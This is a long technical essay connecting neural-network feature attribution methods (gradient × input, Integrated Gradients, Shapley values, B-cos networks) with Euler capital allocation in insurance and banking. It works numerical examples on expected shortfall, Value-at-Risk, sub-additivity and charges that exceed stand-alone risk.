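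Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each input by its average derivative along the line from zero, also gives contributions of 6 and 1. At the point α × (3, 1) on that line, the neurons output 5α and 2α, so both stay active and the derivatives don't change. The function is still not linear, because at the inputs (1, 3) the second neuron is off, the derivatives are 1 and 2, and the contributions are 1 and 6. For positive inputs, the network adds the two inputs and then adds the larger one again.

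If the second neuron has a bias of −1, it outputs 1 instead of 2, and the total falls to 6. Gradient × input still gives 6 and 1, which add up to 7, 1 more than the total. Integrated Gradients gives 4.5 and 1.5, because the neuron switches on only halfway along the line.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, a 2025 paper on training homogeneous networks, notes that Euler's theorem extends to ReLU networks even though they are not differentiable everywhere.

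### Removing the biases from image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues wanted attributions fast enough to compute at every step of training. They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and a variant of ResNet-50, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five highest scores. They also measured how far gradient × input differed from a numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients.

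| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference between attributions, with biases | Difference between attributions, without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain in the last column come from numerical approximation. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for AlexNet and VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rises from 7.44 to 8.88 per cent, an increase of almost a fifth. They advise practitioners to test each model before removing its biases.

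They then compared the quality of the attributions on AlexNet. In one test they blurred the least important pixels first and measured how well the score of the correct category held up. On the bias-free network, gradient × input scored 7.38, the same as Integrated Gradients with 128 gradient evaluations. The plain gradient scored 3.87, about the same as random attributions. Expected Gradients, which averages over several baselines, scored 5.41 when limited to one evaluation.

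The gain is therefore in attribution quality for a given amount of computation. With 128 evaluations, Integrated Gradients on the ordinary AlexNet scored 7.57, slightly better than any method on the bias-free version. Hesse and colleagues give no score for gradient × input on the ordinary AlexNet, so this test cannot show how much homogeneity improved that method.

Hesse and colleagues tested the attributions in training on a medical task, predicting from 118 attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. They used 200 random training sets of only 100 people each and rewarded the network for concentrating its attributions on few attributes, which helps when data are scarce. Expected Gradients needed about 32 reference samples to match gradient × input on the bias-free network, and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training with 32 samples on ImageNet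 would take about 130 times as long.

Multiplying every pixel by a constant such as 0.3 lowers an image's contrast. Such reductions sharply lowered the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy but did not affect the bias-free version's, because homogeneity meant that all its scores shrank by the same factor and stayed in the same order.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth returned to biases in a larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divided each image into 16 patches, deleted one at a time, and checked whether the attributions ranked the patches by how much the score dropped. They first fine-tuned the networks on images with missing patches, so that a gap would not be unfamiliar. Removing ResNet-50's batch normalisation, which rescales activations, improved the results for every attribution method. Removing the remaining biases as well improved almost all of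 them further, although first-guess accuracy fell from 75.8 per cent in the original network to 73.5 per cent.

This is useful evidence, but the test measures how well attributions predict removal effects, which Euler contributions need not predict even in a perfectly homogeneous network. In the example with capital figures of 3 and 1, the first has a contribution of 6, but deleting it lowers the total by 5.

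### Homogeneous networks in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent interest in bias-free networks comes from signal processing, where it is useful in itself for a network's output to scale with its input. *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data* (2026) trains networks to repair clipped audio and overexposed images. If a recording is ten times quieter, its reconstruction should be too. In one example, a network with biases had learned the reconstruction through those biases, so it failed when the signal was divided by ten. Removing the biases fixed the problem.

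*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) uses the same property to clean images at noise levels outside the training range. It also reports that the property is fragile, since adding a single layer normalisation, another component that rescales activations, raised the error in homogeneity by four orders of magnitude. When one of these networks is exactly homogeneous, the Euler rule splits each output pixel among the input pixels, even though the network was not built for attribution.

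B-cos networks are designed to be explainable. They have no biases, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights that shrink when the input vector points away from the unit's own weight vector. The output is therefore a sum of inputs times input-dependent weights. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts language models to this design, *FaCT* (2025) uses it to trace image classifications to concepts, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends it to graph neural networks.

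B-cos explanations add up to the output exactly, but they are not Euler contributions. Suppose a single unit has weight vector (1, 0) and input vector (3, 4), and its weights are scaled by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The B-cos explanation assigns all 1.8 to the first input and nothing to the second. The unit is homogeneous of degree 1, so its Euler contributions also sum to 1.8, but they are 2.95 and −1.15. The second contribution is negative because raising the second input turns the input vector further from the weight vector and lowers the output, which the derivative includes but the B-cos weights do not.

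*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows the same distinction in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Holding certain input-dependent factors constant during differentiation gives a matrix that, multiplied by the input, reproduces the output to about one part in a million. The ordinary derivative multiplied by the input does not reproduce the output. Finding out what happens if a module grows by one per cent still requires the ordinary derivative, even where the other matrix gives contributions that add up more closely to the output.

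Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the integral and compute it exactly in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They note that the shortcut for homogeneous networks does not directly extend to biases or nonzero baselines. They build graph networks whose output is a polynomial of known degree. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, integrates polynomials exactly from a few well-chosen points. With L polynomial blocks, 2ᴸ⁻¹ points suffice, so a network with three blocks needs four gradient evaluations.

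In the simplest case, the method needs the gradient at only one point. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ is not homogeneous, and at (1, 1) gradient × input gives 2 and 1, which sum to 3, although the output is 2. At the halfway point (0.5, 0.5), the derivatives are 1.5 and 0.5, which exactly equal the Integrated Gradients attributions from zero. The number of points doubles with each block, and Feng and colleagues use only a moderate number of blocks because repeated squaring can make activations very large.

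*Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using networks that output the gradient of a homogeneous function by construction and then recovering the function with Euler's identity. A capital model of degree 1 built this way would learn the charge per unit of each part directly. The total would be the sum of each exposure times its charge, so full allocation would hold whatever the training data.

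### What a baseline of zero means

For an insurer, zero exposure to a line means not writing that business, and every point between zero and the full portfolio is a smaller firm with the same mix of business. In a network, someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice can change the attributions completely. The table shows Integrated Gradients for the worked example without biases, again at the inputs (3, 1).

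| Baseline | Output at baseline | First module | Second module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. The last row is useless as an allocation of the full 7 million, but it may be the most informative if modules typically report 2 million, because it credits the second module for being below average.

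Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attributions on molecules, justifies its zero baseline this way, since all 14 of its networks predict that no pattern is present when every input is zero. But this check provides no evidence for a zero baseline in a bias-free network, whose output at zero is always zero, whether or not zero means that anything is absent.

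A zero baseline can be a poor choice for image classifiers, where zero means black. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observe that a black baseline assigns nothing to any black pixel, even if the picture shows a blackbird and its colour identifies it. An insurer, by contrast, is right to charge nothing for zero exposure. In the 2024 comparison by Hesse and colleagues, a uniform baseline gave better results than zero on photographs, even though the test replaced patches with zeros, but the zero baseline did better on synthetic pictures of birds.

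Gradient × input also depends on where an input's unit places zero. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.9 for each degree Celsius, which is 0.5 for each degree Fahrenheit. At 20 °C, or 68 °F, gradient × input assigns the temperature 18 in Celsius and 34 in Fahrenheit. Integrated Gradients assigns it 18 in both if the baseline is the freezing point, 0 °C or 32 °F. Switching from euros to thousands of euros does not change the attribution, because zero is the same amount in both units. Log-odds scores also have a fixed zero, but it corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, so a zero baseline would treat an even chance of an incident as no risk.

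A zero baseline is as natural as in insurance when the inputs are capital figures that fall to zero when a firm stops an activity. For most other inputs, it needs a separate justification, which the network's homogeneity does not provide.

### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up derivatives along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They took this claim from a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. They also claimed that, among path methods, only the one that uses a straight line treats symmetric inputs alike. If both claims were true, the axioms would leave only one possible rule, which would at least settle the choice of method.

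Lundstrom and colleagues show that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when a participant demands more, and that no participant's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which makes paths that double back possible.

The function x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), illustrates the problem. The straight path between these points attributes one half to each variable. Another path could go once around the square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then reach (1, 1) through (1, 0). Integrating the gradient along this path attributes −1 to the first variable and 2 to the second. These sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other three axioms as well. But the attribution of −1 makes no sense, because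 raising either variable never lowers the output on this square.

They fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. For smooth functions, this leaves only averages over paths that never double back. This excludes the detour but not the Shapley value, which averages over all orders of switching inputs from baseline to actual value. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, whereas the Shapley value assigns one half to each. This function is homogeneous of degree 1, so the Euler rule agrees with Integrated Gradients, but Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for Integrated Gradients over the Shapley value somewhat subjective.

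The symmetry argument also had a gap. Lerma and Lucas found in 2021 that a path method can satisfy symmetry even if it follows the straight line only when symmetric inputs have equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) close the gap by also requiring that attributions stay the same when the units of an input and its baseline are converted, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

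Several other sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, including one that starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value splits the output equally between the two inputs, while Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of it to x₁, which enters the product a hundred times as often. This share follows from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, because the function has degree 101 and x₁ times its partial derivative is 100 times the output.

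So the uniqueness claim holds only under stronger axioms, and some of these suit cost sharing better than networks. One requires each attribution to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this appears more sensible for dividing the return on a joint investment, and they think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best. The rules also differ less when a network is nearly linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that for a smooth network, any complete, sensitive and linear attribution equals gradient × input plus a remainder that is zero for a linear function.

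Tasche's return-on-capital argument for the Euler rule does not need any of these axioms. It can also apply to a learned network if the inputs are capital figures, the network sets the firm's total capital, and managers can expand or shrink the activities behind each figure. Pixels are not holdings that earn a return, so for image classifiers the case for gradient × input has to rest on the axioms.

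## Splitting the tail risk of a network's output

Gradient × input splits one output at a time, but a firm holds capital against the range of outputs possible next year. It therefore has to split a risk measure of the network's output over many cases, such as the expected shortfall. The modules' figures differ across these cases, and the network's gradient can too, so the firm needs a rule for combining many gradients into one charge per module.

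### The tail-weighted gradient formula

*Euler allocations in the presence of non-linear reinsurance* (Pesenti, Tsanakas and Millossovich, 2018) gives such a rule for insurers that buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. A reinsurance contract may pay only the part of a loss above a threshold, so an insurer's total loss is often a non-linear function of the losses from its separate lines of business. The rule requires this function to be homogeneous of degree 1, but it need not be linear. A ReLU network without biases also meets this condition.

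Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the uncertain figures from n modules, F the network and Y = F(X) its output. The firm changes its exposure to module i by multiplying Xᵢ by the same factor in every case. If the factor rises from 1 to 1 + h, the output in a given case rises by about h times

Gᵢ = Xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ(X),

which is gradient × input for that case.

The rule covers risk measures that weight each case by its rank. If R is the rank of the output Y, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the risk measure is ρ(Y) = E[Y ζ(R)], where the weights ζ(R) average 1. For expected shortfall at 95 per cent, ζ is 20 for the worst 5 per cent of cases and 0 for all others.

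Finding the derivative takes two steps. Consider first a single quantile of the output. When the exposure rises by h, the quantile moves by h times the average of Gᵢ among the cases located there, for the same reason as in the Value-at-Risk formula for linear portfolios. Next, ρ(Y) is an average of all the quantiles with weights ζ, so its derivative is the same weighted average of their derivatives. The Euler contribution of module i is therefore

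E[Gᵢ ζ(R)].

For expected shortfall, this is the mean of gradient × input over the worst cases. If the network adds up its inputs, Gᵢ equals Xᵢ and the formula gives the module's average loss in the tail, as before. If F is homogeneous of degree 1, the Gᵢ sum to Y in every case, so their weighted averages sum to ρ(Y).

Pesenti and colleagues describe the formula as a corollary of earlier work on sensitivity analysis, including L. Jeff Hong's 2009 result on the derivatives of quantiles. The formula holds only where the derivative exists, and it may not exist at kinks or when cases are tied. Tasche's return-on-capital argument still applies if profit is proportional to exposure and the firm sets its capital equal to ρ(Y).

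### An example with a maximum

Suppose two modules report loss estimates x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs the larger one. It can compute this without bias terms as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The table shows four equally likely cases.

| Case (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient × input, first module | Gradient × input, second module |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (6, 2) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
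| (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The worst half consists of the outputs 5 and 6, so the expected shortfall at 50 per cent is 5.5. Averaging the last two columns over those two rows gives contributions of 3 for the first module and 2.5 for the second, which sum to 5.5. As a check, raising all the first module's figures by 1 per cent changes the output of 6 to 6.06 and raises the expected shortfall by 0.03, which is 1 per cent of that module's contribution.

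Simpler calculations split the tail risk incorrectly here. Averaging the modules' own figures over the worst half, as for a linear portfolio, gives 4 and 3.5, which sum to 7.5. Taking the gradient only once, at the average of the two worst cases, assigns 4 to the first module and nothing to the second. Averaging gradient × input over all four cases gives 1.75 each, which correctly splits the mean output of 3.5 but not the tail risk.

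### Which cases count as the tail

Pesenti and colleagues wrote their paper as a comment on Major's *Distortion measures and homogeneous financial derivatives* (2018), which allocates the risk of reinsurance payments differently. Major ranks the cases by the insurer's gross loss, the sum of its lines before reinsurance, rather than by the payment. With this ranking, the risks of the payment and of the loss the insurer keeps add up to the risk of the gross loss. Pesenti and colleagues reply that an insurer's capital depends on the portfolio it holds after reinsurance, so the ranking should too.

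Major's ranking also requires a second term in the derivative. Scaling up one line changes which cases have the highest gross losses. The cases that swap places have almost equal gross losses, but the contract may pay very different amounts in them, so the swap can change the average payment. The second term accounts for this change and involves the covariance between the payment and the line's loss.

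Pesenti and colleagues compare the two rules on a contract covering two independent lines, with expected losses of 4 and 8 and standard deviations of 2 and about 2.8. The contract pays each line's loss above λ times its expected loss, up to a joint limit. Because the thresholds and the limit grow with the lines, doubling both lines doubles the payment. If a threshold were fixed in euros, the payment would not scale this way. The weights rise gradually with rank, from about 0.7 for the median case to 5 at the 99th percentile.

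| | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, cases ranked by payment | 3.956 | 0.691 |
| Shares of the smaller and larger line | 36.9% and 63.1% | 54.2% and 45.8% |
| Total risk, cases ranked by gross loss | 3.902 | 0.563 |
| Shares of the smaller and larger line | 36.4% and 63.6% | 62.7% and 37.3% |

Raising the thresholds makes the smaller line the riskier one under both rules. Pesenti and colleagues suggest this is because its losses are more skewed, so its very bad years are worse relative to its size. At λ = 1, each line's losses exceed their threshold in a little under half of all years. At λ = 1.8, the smaller line's losses do so in about 7.2 per cent of years and the larger line's in about 2.5 per cent.

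The two rules almost agree at λ = 1, because the years with the largest gross losses mostly also have the largest payments. At λ = 1.8 this overlap is weaker, and the smaller line's share differs by 8.5 percentage points between the rules. The rules agree exactly when the payment depends only on the gross loss and never falls as the gross loss rises, which is rarely true of a trained network.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose the last case in the example with the maximum is (4, 3.5) instead of (1, 2). The two highest outputs are still 5 and 6, so the contributions are still 3 and 2.5. But if the firm ranks the cases by x₁ + x₂, the worst half is (6, 2) and (4, 3.5). The average output in these cases is 5, and the first module receives all of it.

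A firm therefore has to decide which total defines a bad case before it splits the tail risk. If the network's output sets the capital, the firm has to rank cases by that output, because otherwise the contributions are not derivatives of the capital. A bank for which AI losses are one item among many would instead rank cases by its total loss, including the network's output.

The split also depends on how cases within the tail are weighted. In the example with the maximum, the geometric tail expectation, which counts each worst case equally, splits the risk 50 to 50, whereas expected shortfall assigns 54.5 per cent to the first module. Such differences often shrink at extreme confidence levels. Mohammed and Furman prove that if a module's share under either measure approaches a limit as the confidence level rises, its share under the other approaches the same limit, provided that the ratio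 of expected shortfall to Value-at-Risk stays bounded, as it does in every standard model of the tail.

### Attribution at each output level

In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021) apply the same mathematics to explaining neural networks. Their method, MACQ, averages gradient × input over the cases at one quantile of the output, which gives each input's contribution to the output's Value-at-Risk at that level. In the example with the maximum, MACQ attributes the whole output to the first module when the output is 6 and to the second when it is 5. Averaging the results over all levels above 95 per cent gives the contributions to expected shortfall.

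Merz and colleagues use a network with biases and the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. The network is not homogeneous, so the contributions do not sum to the output. They reduce the error by measuring the inputs from a carefully chosen reference point and by including second derivatives, which capture interactions between inputs. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), gradient × input gives contributions of 1 and 1, which sum to 2, although the output is 1. The interaction is also 1, and subtracting half of it from each contribution leaves 0.5 and 0.5. This correction is exact for quadratic functions but only approximate for a network.

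They tested the method on 17,379 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The network predicted the share of rentals by casual rather than registered users from the time, date and weather. Month, hour, temperature and whether it was a working day mattered most overall, but their importance varied with the output level. Before they added the interactions, temperature, month and working day explained the 20 per cent quantile, while the hour became important at the 60 per cent quantile. With the interactions included, the contributions matched the output's quantiles quite well.

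Merz and colleagues then trained four networks on the same data and judged the attributions to be rather robust. However, they compared only the sums of the contributions across networks, not the amounts for individual inputs, which have to be stable for capital allocation.

### Shapley values for a model's risk

*Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) uses Shapley values instead of derivatives to split the risk of a model's output. It treats an input as absent by holding it at the same baseline value in every case. The shares sum to the total risk, less any risk at the baseline, whether or not the model is homogeneous. For the two insurance lines with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the Shapley shares are 2 and 3, compared with Euler contributions of 1.8 and 3.2.

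In the original example with the maximum and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values happen to equal the Euler contributions of 3 and 2.5. Changing the last case from (1, 2) to (4, 3.5) changes the Shapley values to 3.125 and 2.375 but leaves the Euler contributions the same. The changed case is not among the two worst when both modules are present, but it is when either module is set to zero. The Shapley values therefore depend partly on cases outside the firm's actual tail.

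Pesenti and colleagues' formula gives an exact split of tail risk for non-linear networks that are homogeneous of degree 1. Chen argues that the Euler rule cannot be directly extended to complex non-linear models because it requires this homogeneity, and the objection is fair for most trained networks.

Chen's main experiment uses neural networks to predict the daily returns of Tesla and Google shares from the returns of 12 industries. Chen treats the prediction error as a thirteenth input, because share prices also move for reasons specific to a company. In 2023, consumer durables was the largest industry contributor to Tesla's expected shortfall over the worst 5 per cent of days. For Google, the largest contributor was the prediction error, which splitting only the network's output would have left out. Similarly, if only a learned risk aggregator's output is split, no module is allocated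 the losses that the aggregator fails to predict.

In another experiment, Chen splits the risk of a call option on the S&P 500 share index. The option's price is a non-linear function of the index, its volatility and the interest rate. Under the market changes of 2008, the price has a standard deviation of 19.6, of which Chen attributes 13.8 to the index, 5.7 to volatility and 0.1 to the interest rate.

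Shapley values take more computation than the gradient formula. With thirteen inputs, an exact Shapley calculation needs the risk for each of the 8,192 combinations of present and absent inputs. The gradient formula needs one run of the network over all the cases, then one gradient for each case in the tail.

### Splitting accuracy instead of risk

Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, also extends the Euler rule to trained models, but splits the reduction in average prediction error relative to a simple baseline prediction. This reduction is generally not homogeneous in the inputs, so Hentschel applies the Integrated Gradients formula to the prediction error instead of the output and averages the results over all cases.

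Hentschel's contributions can differ from a split of the output, for example in a model that adds two inputs. In one case the inputs are (2, 0) and the true value is 2, so the first input reduces the squared error from 4 to 0. In another case the inputs are (0, 2) and the true value is 0, so the second input raises the squared error from 0 to 4. Averaged over both cases, gradient × input is 1 for each input. Hentschel's contributions are 2 for the first input and −2 for the second, because the second makes the predictions worse.

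Hentschel compared the method with SHAP, a tool that explains predictions with Shapley values, on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The two methods' rankings of the inputs had a correlation of 0.86. Hentschel then randomly flipped some of the recorded outcomes without changing the model. Flipping 9 per cent of them roughly halved the correlation, and flipping 17 per cent reduced it to zero.

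For a neural network that predicted house prices, the attributions from Hentschel's method had a rank correlation of 0.10 with SHAP and 0.69 with SAGE, which uses Shapley values to split accuracy among the inputs. Hentschel's method took 12 seconds, compared with 890 for SAGE.

These experiments are good evidence that explaining predictions and explaining accuracy are different tasks, but neither task produces a capital charge. A module that correctly estimates large losses may contribute heavily to both accuracy and tail risk. Its high Euler contribution then reflects how risky the measured activity is, and is no reason to remove the module.

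### How few cases determine the split

Hentschel also estimates standard errors from how much the contributions vary between cases. The same approach gives a rough standard error for contributions to expected shortfall, but it uses only the cases in the tail. In a typical example from *Efficient XVA Management*, a 2014 paper on pricing and hedging derivatives, expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is an average over only 62 of 2,500 scenarios.

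Suppose that each of these 62 cases belongs entirely to one of two modules, as in the example with the maximum. If both modules are equally likely and the outputs are similar in size, the standard error of a module's share is 0.5/√62, or about 6 percentage points. A module whose true share is 50 per cent could easily appear to have 40 or 60 per cent.

The problem grows with the confidence level. Fang, Shen and Wang (2026) point out in *Importance Sampling Enhanced with the COS Method for the Portfolio Risk Allocation* that at 99.9 per cent, an ordinary simulation produces only about one tail case per thousand. With 10,000 simulated cases, the standard error in the same example would be about 16 percentage points.

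Even with a million simulated cases per sample, the reinsurance example has standard errors of 0.6 percentage points at λ = 1.8. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 10,000 cases would give a standard error of about 6 points, which is about 70% of the 8.5-point difference between the two ways of ranking cases.

Value-at-Risk contributions are even harder to estimate. For continuous losses, cases exactly at the quantile have probability zero, so the contributions cannot be simulated directly (*Avoiding zero probability events when computing Value at Risk contributions*, 2020). The usual remedy is to average over a band around the quantile. Merz and colleagues similarly smooth their results across neighbouring ranks. A wider band gives a steadier estimate but includes cases with a different mix of contributions.

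Importance sampling can help if the firm has a model that generates cases. It simulates severe losses more often than they would occur and reduces their weights to compensate. Fang and colleagues apply it to loan portfolios by concentrating on economic conditions likely to cause large losses. On a portfolio with eleven common risk factors, their version gave narrower intervals than a standard one, especially for tail contributions. A firm with only a record of past incidents cannot generate more cases this way.

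The contributions are also difficult to check against later losses. *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (Koike, Chen and Lin, 2024) explains that no scoring rule can evaluate forecasts of these contributions alone. An evaluator first has to compare the models' forecasts of the portfolio's Value-at-Risk, the threshold that determines which cases are in the tail. If one model forecasts this threshold more accurately than another, their contributions are not comparable.

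## Whether a module is charged more than its stand-alone risk

A module's Euler contribution can exceed the capital the module would need by itself, even when the firm has plenty of data and the contributions add up exactly to the total. Actuaries usually regard this as a defect, because combining risks is supposed to save capital. It can happen only with some of the functions that turn the separate risks into a total, and a neural network can easily learn one of them.

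### Coherent allocations and the core

Denault gives the name "no undercut" to the condition that no group of parts may pay for more than its own risk. If Kᵢ is the charge to part i and Lᵢ its loss, every group M, even a single part, must satisfy

Σ Kᵢ ≤ ρ(Σ Lᵢ), with both sums taken over the parts in M.

A coherent allocation must also satisfy full allocation, symmetry (equal charges for parts that add the same risk to every group) and riskless allocation (full credit for a sure amount of cash).

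In game theory, the core is the set of allocations that satisfy full allocation and no undercut. For the two independent insurance lines with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the charges must sum to 5, with at most 3 for the first line and at most 4 for the second. The first line's charge must therefore be at least 1 and the second's at least 2. The Euler split of 1.8 and 3.2 lies within these limits, but so do the Shapley split of 2 and 3 and the split in proportion to stand-alone risk, 2.14 and 2.86.

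The core becomes much smaller if parts can join a group fractionally. In *Fuzzy Games*, Aubin (1982) gives each player a participation rate between 0 and 1, which can also represent the probability that the player takes part. A group made up of the whole first line and 85 per cent of the second has a standard deviation of √(9 + 0.85² × 16), or about 4.53, but its Shapley charges come to 2 + 0.85 × 3 = 4.55. This group would be slightly better off alone, so the Shapley split is not in the core with fractional groups. The group's Euler charges come to 4.52, slightly less than its standard deviation.

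Aubin's solution to such a game is the set of slopes of the loss function at full participation. This set contains only the gradient if the function is smooth there, and more than one slope if it has a kink. Aubin proves that the set is exactly the core when the loss function is homogeneous and sub-additive, so in the smooth case the Euler split is the core's only member. Aubin claims only that this solution unifies competing ones, not that it is a good one. The ordinary Shapley value is also a gradient of this kind if the losses of fractional groups are defined suitably.

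Denault brought this theory to risk capital. Kalkbrener's *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation* (2005) proves that an allocation satisfying the main axioms described earlier, including linearity and the rule that no part is charged more than its stand-alone risk, exists if and only if the risk measure is sub-additive and homogeneous of degree 1.

Unless the risk measure is sub-additive, no linear allocation rule can guarantee that each part is charged at most its stand-alone risk. If a firm consists of X and Y, linearity makes their two charges add up to the firm's risk. If neither charge exceeds the part's own risk, the firm's risk cannot exceed the sum of the two stand-alone risks, which is the condition for sub-additivity.

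Canna, Centrone and Rosazza Gianin (2021), in *Capital Allocation Rules and the No-Undercut Property*, regard no undercut as the main requirement and note that full allocation is not always needed. Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, match full allocation with homogeneity of the risk measure, no undercut with sub-additivity, and riskless allocation with the property that a sure amount of cash lowers risk by that amount. But they prove that, for a risk measure with all three properties, the Euler rule satisfies symmetry in general only if the measure is linear, in which case diversification never reduces risk.

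A small example shows how the Euler rule can fail symmetry. In four equally likely cases, part A loses 4, 0, 0 and 0, and part B loses 0, 3, 1 and 0. The expected shortfall over the worst half is 2 for each part alone and 3.5 for both together. Removing either part therefore lowers the risk by 1.5, so symmetry requires equal charges of 1.75. The Euler rule charges 2 to A and 1.5 to B. These charges are more useful to a manager, because one per cent more of A adds more risk than one per cent more of B. The Euler rule does satisfy Aubin's much weaker symmetry axiom, which requires only that renaming the players leave the result unchanged.

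### Why sub-additivity keeps charges below stand-alone risk

Let f(u) be the total risk at exposures u, and let v be the exposures of one part or group, with zeros for all other parts. Suppose the firm adds a small fraction h of this group to its portfolio. If f is sub-additive and homogeneous of degree 1,

f(u + hv) ≤ f(u) + f(hv) = f(u) + h f(v).

Subtracting f(u) from both sides and dividing by h gives

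(f(u + hv) − f(u)) / h ≤ f(v).

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes Σ vᵢ ∂f/∂uᵢ, the group's Euler contribution. This contribution therefore never exceeds f(v), the group's stand-alone risk.

Conversely, if contributions never exceed stand-alone risk in any portfolio, the measure must be sub-additive, by the argument about X and Y above. The condition must hold in every portfolio, because it can hold in one and fail in another. Tasche states this equivalence for functions that are differentiable at the portfolios in question. They need not be differentiable at zero exposure, and usually are not, because a function that is homogeneous of degree 1 and differentiable there must be linear.

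The same inequality also gives a lower limit. Everything outside the group is allocated at most its own stand-alone risk, f(u − v), so the group's share is at least the remainder, f(u) − f(u − v), which is its removal effect. Under sub-additivity, the group's allocation therefore lies between its removal effect and its stand-alone risk.

| | First line | Second line | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
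| Euler contribution | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Stand-alone risk | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The statement that "marginal contributions" add up to less than the total is therefore true only if the term means removal effects.

Tasche measures diversification by dividing the last two rows of the table. The whole portfolio's risk is 5/7, or 71 per cent, of the summed stand-alone risks. The ratio is 60 per cent for the first line and 80 per cent for the second. Since the first line's ratio is below the portfolio's, holding slightly more of that line improves diversification. A ratio near 100 per cent for the whole portfolio would mean that the lines nearly always have their bad years together.

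Some firms scale the removal effects up until they sum to the total, which here gives 1.67 and 3.33. Tasche warns that the results generally give the wrong signals about which part to expand, and Scaringi and Bianchetti add that the calculation becomes unstable when the removal effects are small. Scaling can also penalize a hedge. With the correlation of −0.9 used earlier, the total is 1.84 and the first line, which is the hedge, receives a credit under the Euler rule. Both removal effects are negative, −2.16 and −1.16, because each line offsets much of the other's risk. Scaling them to sum to 1.84 reverses their signs and charges the hedge 1.20, almost twice the 0.64 charged to the second line.

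### Charges above stand-alone risk under Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk is homogeneous but not sub-additive, so a module can be charged more than its stand-alone risk. Suppose a bank holds two independent loans, each with a 4 per cent chance of default. The bank would lose 200 if the first defaulted and 300 if the second did. At the 95 per cent level, each loan alone has a Value-at-Risk of zero. The pair has a Value-at-Risk of 200, because the chance of at least one default is 7.84 per cent and the chance of losing more than 200 is 4 per cent.

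More generally, the Value-at-Risk of this pair is the smaller of the two possible losses, so the Euler rule charges everything to the loan with the smaller loss, as in Holden's example. The first loan's charge of 200 is far above its stand-alone risk of zero, but no more than it could lose. Holden notes that Euler contributions to Value-at-Risk, unlike allocations based on covariance, can never exceed a part's largest possible loss, because each is an average of the part's own losses.

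Expected shortfall gives a different result for the same loans. The stand-alone figures are 160 and 240. The Euler contributions are 46.4 and 240, which sum to 286.4. The second loan gets no benefit from diversification because every case in which it defaults is among the worst 5 per cent.

Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. Tasche reports that in credit portfolios, the lack of sub-additivity more often produces contributions above stand-alone risk than a total above the sum of the stand-alone risks. Holden thinks the problem is mainly academic, since most practitioners report that diversification reduces their total by about 30 per cent. But one part can still be charged more than its stand-alone risk when the total falls by that much. Anyone who has to justify individual charges should therefore compare each with its stand-alone figure, even when diversification reduces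 the total.

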